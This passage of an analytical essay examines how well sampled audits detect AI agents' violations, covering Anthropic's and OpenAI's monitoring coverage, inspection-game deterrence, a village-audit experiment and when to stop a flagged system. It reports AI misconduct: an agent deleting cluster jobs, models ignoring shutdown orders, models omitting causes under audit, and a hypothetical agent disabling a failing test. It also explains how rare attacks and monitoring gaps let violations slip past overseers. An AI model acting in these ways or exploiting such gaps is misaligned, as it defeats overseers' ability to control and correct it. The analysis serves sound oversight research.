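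In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi cites the episode as a reason to doubt the company's assurance that it would notice if its models misbehaved badly, since it noticed the incidents only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. This is a fair criticism of the monitoring's coverage. It is weaker evidence about how well the monitors recognize violations in the traffic they do read, because these transcripts were not part of that traffic.

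An unlogged output is worse than an unsampled one because nobody can review it later. The August commentary recounts a case from the *Risk Report* in which an employee's AI use was neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and one of the agent's helper agents deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

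By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents. This should raise the lowest inspection probabilities, which matter most to the bound, though the probability is still zero for the uses that remain unmonitored.

### One attack or several

Anthropic also expects that a model that attacked at all would probably do so more than once, which would make Anthropic's monitoring sample more likely to include an attack. It makes an exception for attacks that themselves prevent later ones, for instance by changing the model. The report supports this argument with a small calculation.

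Suppose a model gets *n* good opportunities and attacks on each with the same probability, independently. It is most likely to attack exactly once if that probability is 1/*n*. With 100 opportunities and a probability of 1%, the chance of no attack is 37%, the chance of exactly one is 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. So even at the probability that makes a single attack most likely, there is a 63% chance that the model never attacks or attacks at least twice.

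The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that a model that attacks once will probably attack again. It includes the 37% of cases with no attack among the reassuring ones, and an overseer who wants to detect attacks has to leave those out. Of the cases with at least one attack, 58% have exactly one. For a model that attacks even more rarely, with a probability of 0.1% per opportunity, that share is 95%.

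If each attack takes a single exchange and auditors sample 25% of exchanges, a model that attacks on 1% of its opportunities gives them a 35% chance of sampling at least one attack, given that it attacks at all. If the model attacks on 10% of its opportunities, the chance is 92%. Sampling therefore works well against a model that attacks often, but against one that rarely attacks, it does little better than the 25% bound for a single violation.

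Two points support Anthropic's position. The attacks it has in mind would mostly take many steps, and each step that appears in the traffic is another chance for the sample to catch the attack. The company also considers it unlikely that a model would control its own rate of attack well enough to stop at one. But a model that misbehaves only in some rare situation would produce equally few bad outputs without controlling its rate.

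### What outsiders can check

OpenAI has said that it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic. That figure is the share of traffic that a monitor covers, while Anthropic's 25% is the chance that a monitor reads a given exchange within the traffic it covers, so the difference between them doesn't show that OpenAI's monitoring is more thorough. Anthropic's reasoning monitor also reads everything in its largest class.

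METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher into OpenAI for three weeks in July and August 2026, partly to estimate the monitoring coverage. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that they estimated the share of agent traffic eligible for monitoring at 75% to 94%. That estimate covers all internal agents running on models at least as capable as GPT-5.5. For coding agents alone, which are the fairer comparison with the 99.9% figure, the share was 99.2%, according to Constantin's *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (2026). That leaves 0.8% of the traffic outside the monitoring, eight times the 0.1% implied by the 99.9% figure.

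Constantin also reports that a fault left about 10% of the eligible coding traffic unmonitored from May to July. OpenAI's staff had already noticed the fault, and they fixed it during the visit. With the fault, the monitor covered about 89% of the coding traffic. When the visit began, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models practise tasks for rewards.

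If OpenAI's monitor reads every eligible exchange and violations are spread randomly across all agent traffic, it would have a 75% to 94% chance of seeing a single violation and at least a 94% chance of seeing one or more of two, which almost no sampling scheme matches. It would see none if the violations were all in the 6% to 25% of traffic it doesn't read. At coverage this high, the guarantee hardly depends on the sampling formula and depends mainly on where the gaps are and how well the monitor recognizes violations in what it reads.

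GovAI argues that outsiders cannot judge from such figures how effective the monitoring is overall. The table of stages above supports this. For one of Anthropic's monitors, a reader can fill in the first three rows but has to guess the fourth, and the figure for the third comes from five transcripts. For Anthropic's other monitor and for OpenAI, the reader has to guess more of the rows. GovAI asks companies to report two figures on seeded transcripts, which would fill the gap.

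The test wouldn't have to be large. If Anthropic had put 50 transcripts into the traffic instead of five and 40 had come through, the best estimate for the filter would still be 80%, but the figure an overseer could assume with 95% confidence would rise from 34% to about 68%. The number of violations needed for a 95% chance of detection at the 25% rate, again assuming perfect human readers, would fall from 36 to 18.

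Outside reviewers can help where a company cannot publish the details. According to the August commentary, the internal version of Anthropic's August report describes specific monitoring weaknesses that the public version leaves out. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of that internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

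The reviewers worked from the report alone and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had less access than Anthropic described in a later announcement about independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed none, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewing a document can test the company's reasoning, but it adds no new measurement of how many violations the monitors and their human readers recognize. To measure that, reviewers need access to the system itself, which the two researchers had at OpenAI.

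## What a detection guarantee is worth

Suppose an overseer's audits have a 95% chance of catching an AI that commits a given number of violations. A clean audit would not make it 95% certain that no violations occurred. Audits also come too late to prevent the violations they find, they deter only an AI that has something to lose, and a catch does no good unless somebody acts on it.

### Reading a clean audit

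Suppose each output has an independent 2% chance of an audit, and reviewers recognize every violation they read. Before the audit, the overseer thinks it equally likely that the AI committed 20 violations and that it committed none. The audit finds nothing. That was certain to happen if the AI was innocent, but it also had a probability of 0.98²⁰, or 67%, if the AI was guilty. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the AI committed the 20 violations is now

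(0.5 × 0.67) / (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 1) = 40%

The clean audit has lowered the chance of guilt only from 50% to 40%. A stronger audit lowers it further, but the answer still depends on the overseer's starting estimate, or *prior*:

| Chance of violations before the audit | After a clean audit with 33% detection | After a clean audit with 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 31% |
| 50% | 40% | 5% |
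| 10% | 7% | 0.6% |

Election auditors disagree about which of these two probabilities an audit should control. *Bayesian Audits Are Average But Risk-Limiting Audits are Above Average* (Glazer, Spertus and Stark, 2020) compares two ways of checking a reported result against a sample of paper ballots. A risk-limiting audit ensures a large chance of correcting the result if it is wrong, much as the lower bound ensures a chance of detection if there are violations. A Bayesian audit limits the probability that the result is wrong, which is defined only once someone has chosen a prior for how people voted. Because this probability is an average over many hypothetical elections, the audit may still have a poor chance of correcting a wrong result in the actual election.

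An overseer can also report a clean audit without using a prior. If the overseer audits 200 of 10,000 outputs and finds no violations, they can say that the audit would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one if there had been 148 or more.

A long run of clean audits is stronger evidence than a single clean audit only if a guilty AI would keep violating. Suppose the AI is equally likely to commit 20 violations every week or none. Eight clean weeks then lower the chance of guilt from 50% to about 4%. If a guilty AI would instead have committed 20 violations in the first week and then stopped, the first clean week lowers the chance to 40% and the other seven add nothing. In either case, if there is a 10% chance that reviewers can't recognize this kind of violation at all, no number of clean audits can bring the chance of guilt below 9%.

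### The cost of delay

If 2% of outputs are audited at random, an AI that keeps committing violations will commit 50 on average by the time one is selected for audit, counting that one. If it commits 100 a day, each hour of delay before someone reads the selected output and stops the AI adds about four more, and a week's delay adds 700.

Waiting until the end of the week to draw the sample guards against leaks, but it leaves the AI running all week. Suppose the AI produces 10,000 outputs a week, 100 of them violations, and the overseer audits 200. Even if reviews are instant, the AI will have committed an average of 115 violations by the end of the week in which an audit first finds one. If each output instead has an independent 2% chance of being audited and is reviewed immediately, the average is 50. Drawing 40 outputs at the end of each of five working days gives an average of about 60,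 while still drawing the sample after the outputs are final.

Audits that are likely to detect one violation can also miss most of the others. If an AI makes 100 fraudulent payments and the overseer audits a random 5% of all payments, the audits have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one fraudulent payment, but they catch only five on average. Someone then has to search the logs for the rest, which is much easier once they know what to look for.

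In Rothenstein and Zamir's game-theoretic model (*Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, 2002), the inspector's loss grows in proportion to the time between violation and detection. Avenhaus makes a similar assumption for a nuclear or chemical plant, where a thorough inspection at the end of each year will find any violation and extra inspections during the year only find it sooner. Without the extra inspections, a violation on 1 January goes unnoticed for a year. One surprise inspection on a random date cuts the average delay to six months, or to nine if the inspectors have only an even chance of noticing the violation.

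*Timely inspection and deterrence* instead uses a *critical time*, the longest interval within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to achieve its purpose. Many harms from an AI have a similar deadline. Suppose a bank can recall a fraudulent transfer for two days, and reviewers are equally likely to reach an output selected for audit at any time in the ten days after the AI produces it. At a 5% audit rate, the chance of recovering a given transfer is 1%. For a published secret or a deleted archive with no backup, the critical time is zero, so detection can only help to prevent later violations.

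### When detection deters

An audit might prevent violations indirectly, if the prospect of it puts the inspectee off. Whether it does depends on the gain from a violation that escapes, *g*, the loss from one that an audit catches, *l*, and the detection probability, *q*. Count good behaviour as zero. Then

average payoff from violating = (1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *l*

This is negative, so that a calculating inspectee does better by behaving, when

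*q* > *g* / (*g* + *l*)

Avenhaus derives this condition for a state that has signed an arms control treaty. If the loss equals the gain, the detection probability must exceed 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, 10% is enough, and if there is no loss, only certain detection removes the incentive. In the ticket game, dodging the fare saves €3 if it succeeds and costs €57 more than a ticket if it fails, so the same condition gives a check rate of 3 / (3 + 57), or 5%.

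At a 5% detection probability, the loss must exceed 19 times the gain. The same ratio applies to an inspectee that plans to keep violating until an audit stops it, because it can expect 19 undetected violations before it is caught and loses *l*.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they make good behaviour less attractive. In another of Avenhaus's models, an honest inspectee faces a false accusation with probability α and loses *f* if accused. The detection probability must then exceed (*g* + α*f*) / (*g* + *l*). If the gain *g* is 1 and the loss *l* is 19, the threshold is 5% without false alarms. It rises to 7.5% if one honest inspectee in ten faces a false accusation and loses 5 as a result.

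### Announcing the plan

An inspector can strengthen deterrence by announcing an inspection plan and committing to it, which game theorists call *inspector leadership*. Von Stengel, building on Michael Maschler's 1966 work, analyzes a game with two days, one inspection and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation. The inspector comes on the first day with probability one third, with or without an announcement. If a caught violation harms the inspector half as much as an undetected one, the inspectee violates on the first day with probability two thirds when there is no commitment, but complies until the inspection has taken place when there is one. The commitment reduces the inspector's expected loss from two thirds of the loss from an undetected violation to one third.

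The announcement works because it leaves the inspectee indifferent between behaving and violating. If the inspectee still violated, the inspector could make behaving the better choice by announcing a very slightly higher chance of inspection. An overseer who decides at random, separately for each output, whether to audit it can announce the audit rate without weakening the detection guarantee.

The inspectee must also believe that the inspector will keep inspecting. If deterrence works, inspections find nothing and start to look like a waste of money. Agarwal and colleagues describe this problem for AI training. Stronger penalties can deter a model from misbehaving, but they also give its auditor less reason to audit, because audits then produce mostly expense and false alarms. A public lottery that anyone can recompute, like the one proposed for the network of strangers' computers, would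 reveal whether the overseer had quietly stopped.

### Announced audits in Indonesian villages

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the threat of audits in 608 villages on Java. Each was about to surface a dirt road, typically with a government grant of about $8,800. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen subdistricts, villages learned after receiving the grant, but before starting to build, that an audit was certain. When the roads were finished, engineers dug samples from them to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. The researchers combined these estimates with local prices and wages to work out each road's likely cost, then compared it with what the village said it had spent.

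About 27.7% of the reported spending on the main items in the road was missing in villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. The difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but it is slightly larger and meets that standard when culverts and retaining walls are included. Villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for a visit, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors demanded.

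More surprisingly, a lot of money was still missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were usually breaches of procedure, such as a missing receipt, which don't prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so even with a 100% chance of inspection, the chance of punishment was much lower. Audits had the most effect where the village head faced an election within two years, and Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending was missing there. Project officials who expected an audit also gave more jobs to their relatives, perhaps because the auditors didn't check who worked on the road.

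It is hard to draw conclusions about AI systems from this experiment. The officials risked embarrassment at a public meeting, having to return the money, and defeat at the next election, all of which they disliked without being taught to. The experiment also compared a small chance of an audit with a certain audit, so it doesn't show what raising the audit rate from 2% to 5% would do. The possible shift from stealing money to hiring relatives seems more likely to carry over, since an AI trained under audits may also move toward whatever the audits don't cover.

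### What an AI stands to lose

The lower bound on detection holds whatever the AI's goals are, but deterrence depends on *g* and *l*. During training, developers can set the penalty. Agarwal and colleagues borrow Gary Becker's 1968 theory that offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the risk and severity of punishment. In their system, though, a penalty is an adjustment to the model's parameters that makes the penalized behaviour less likely, which can work whether or not the model is averse to being penalized. If the parameters stay fixed after release, catching a bad output doesn't change the model until someone retrains it, so deterrence is possible only if the model takes the consequences of being caught into account.

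Language models can respond to audits. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to report which factors had caused a result. They left out more of the real causes when the chance of an audit depended on what they reported. The effect was strong when the incentives were explicit and weaker when the models had to learn them over repeated rounds. But the models were responding to a score in a game, so the result doesn't show that they would treat retraining or shutdown as a loss.

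*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models would obey orders to stop, which were inserted into records of programming and other computer tasks. The models had a way to check that an order really came from the operator. Across 63,000 trials, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set. When models gave a reason for not complying, it was usually that the order looked suspicious or that they wanted to finish the work, though *ShutdownMod* cautions that a stated reason may not be the real one. Still, the results give little sign that these models regard shutdown itself as a serious loss.

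If an AI cares mainly about finishing its task, a later audit does little to deter it. Suppose a coding agent disables a failing test so that it can report success. By the time a reviewer reads the transcript, the task is over and the agent has what it wanted. Shutting it down would only prevent it from doing future tasks, which it may not care about.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown require substantial further assumptions and evidence. This also casts doubt on shutdown as a deterrent, because an AI with no reason to resist shutdown has no reason to fear it. A developer could in principle train a model to fear shutdown, but that would give it a motive to escape its overseers.

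### After a catch

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection won't deter violators who expect to gain more than they lose from the consequences. His 1961 article, which Roberts (2001) discusses in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, distinguishes measures that only restore the situation before the violation from measures that also punish it. If the response only restores that situation, a violator can hope to gain and has nothing to lose, so *l* is zero. This is the case when an overseer deletes a falsified result and reruns the task, which limits the damage but leaves the same model free to try again.

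Roberts also describes how disputes over evidence can delay a response. In the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to convince many of its own allies. Roberts adds that other governments sometimes find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join penalties. A company that earns money from a model has a similar reason to want more proof.

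It helps to decide in advance how much evidence should trigger each response. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes such a scale for groups of AI agents that may be colluding. A weak flag leads to closer scrutiny, stronger evidence to limits on communication, and very strong evidence to sanctions.

Most weak flags will be false alarms if violations are rare. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), an AI auditor caught 81.5% of unsafe agent transcripts but also flagged 11.8% of safe ones. Another version used tuned rules to decide when to run a tuned auditor. It caught 72.8% of unsafe transcripts and flagged 5.9% of safe ones. If one transcript in a thousand is unsafe, only one flag in 146 is genuine for the original auditor and one in 82 for the tuned version.

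Whether to stop a system after an alarm depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let *C* be the cost of stopping a useful system unnecessarily, and *H* the net harm avoided by stopping one that is violating. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds *C* / (*C* + *H*). If an unnecessary stop costs $1 million and stopping a violating system saves $20 million, the threshold is 4.8%. A single flag from the tuned auditor has only a 1.2% chance of being genuine, which is too low to justify a stop. Suppose a second reviewer, whose errors are unrelated to the auditor's, confirms 80% of genuine flags and 5% of false ones. A confirmed flag then has a 16.5% chance of being genuine, which justifies a stop even though the alarm is still probably false. A less costly response, such as suspending one of the agent's permissions, has a lower threshold.

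The overseer also needs a way to stop the system that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. When Biyani and colleagues sent stop orders as plain text that the models couldn't verify, Qwen failed to comply 47.5% of the time on one set of tasks, and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply 23% of the time. Some models also obeyed fake orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 trials in which the researchers had planted a fake stop order in a file or query result that it read while working. An overseer who ends the process directly avoids both problems.

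One confirmed violation can justify action against every copy of a model, because the copies have the same parameters and a tendency in one is probably present in the rest. Catching one clerk stealing, by contrast, is little reason to dismiss the others. Rare violations are also easier to detect when a catch in any copy counts against all of them. If 100 copies each commit a single violation, a 2% audit has a 2% chance of catching any given copy but an 87% chance of catching at least one. Stopping all the copies loses more if the alarm is false but prevents more harm if it is genuine, so the threshold for stopping need not change much.

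The argument is weaker if the violation came from the copy's circumstances, such as an unusual prompt or a document containing malicious instructions. The overseer can test this by giving fresh copies the same recorded situation many times, without access to anything they could damage. If many of them repeat the violation, the overseer has good reason to withdraw the model from all similar work. If none does, restricting the original agent and looking for the cause may be enough. Until the test is finished, the overseer can send the riskiest tasks to an older model, since other copies may be committing the same violation.
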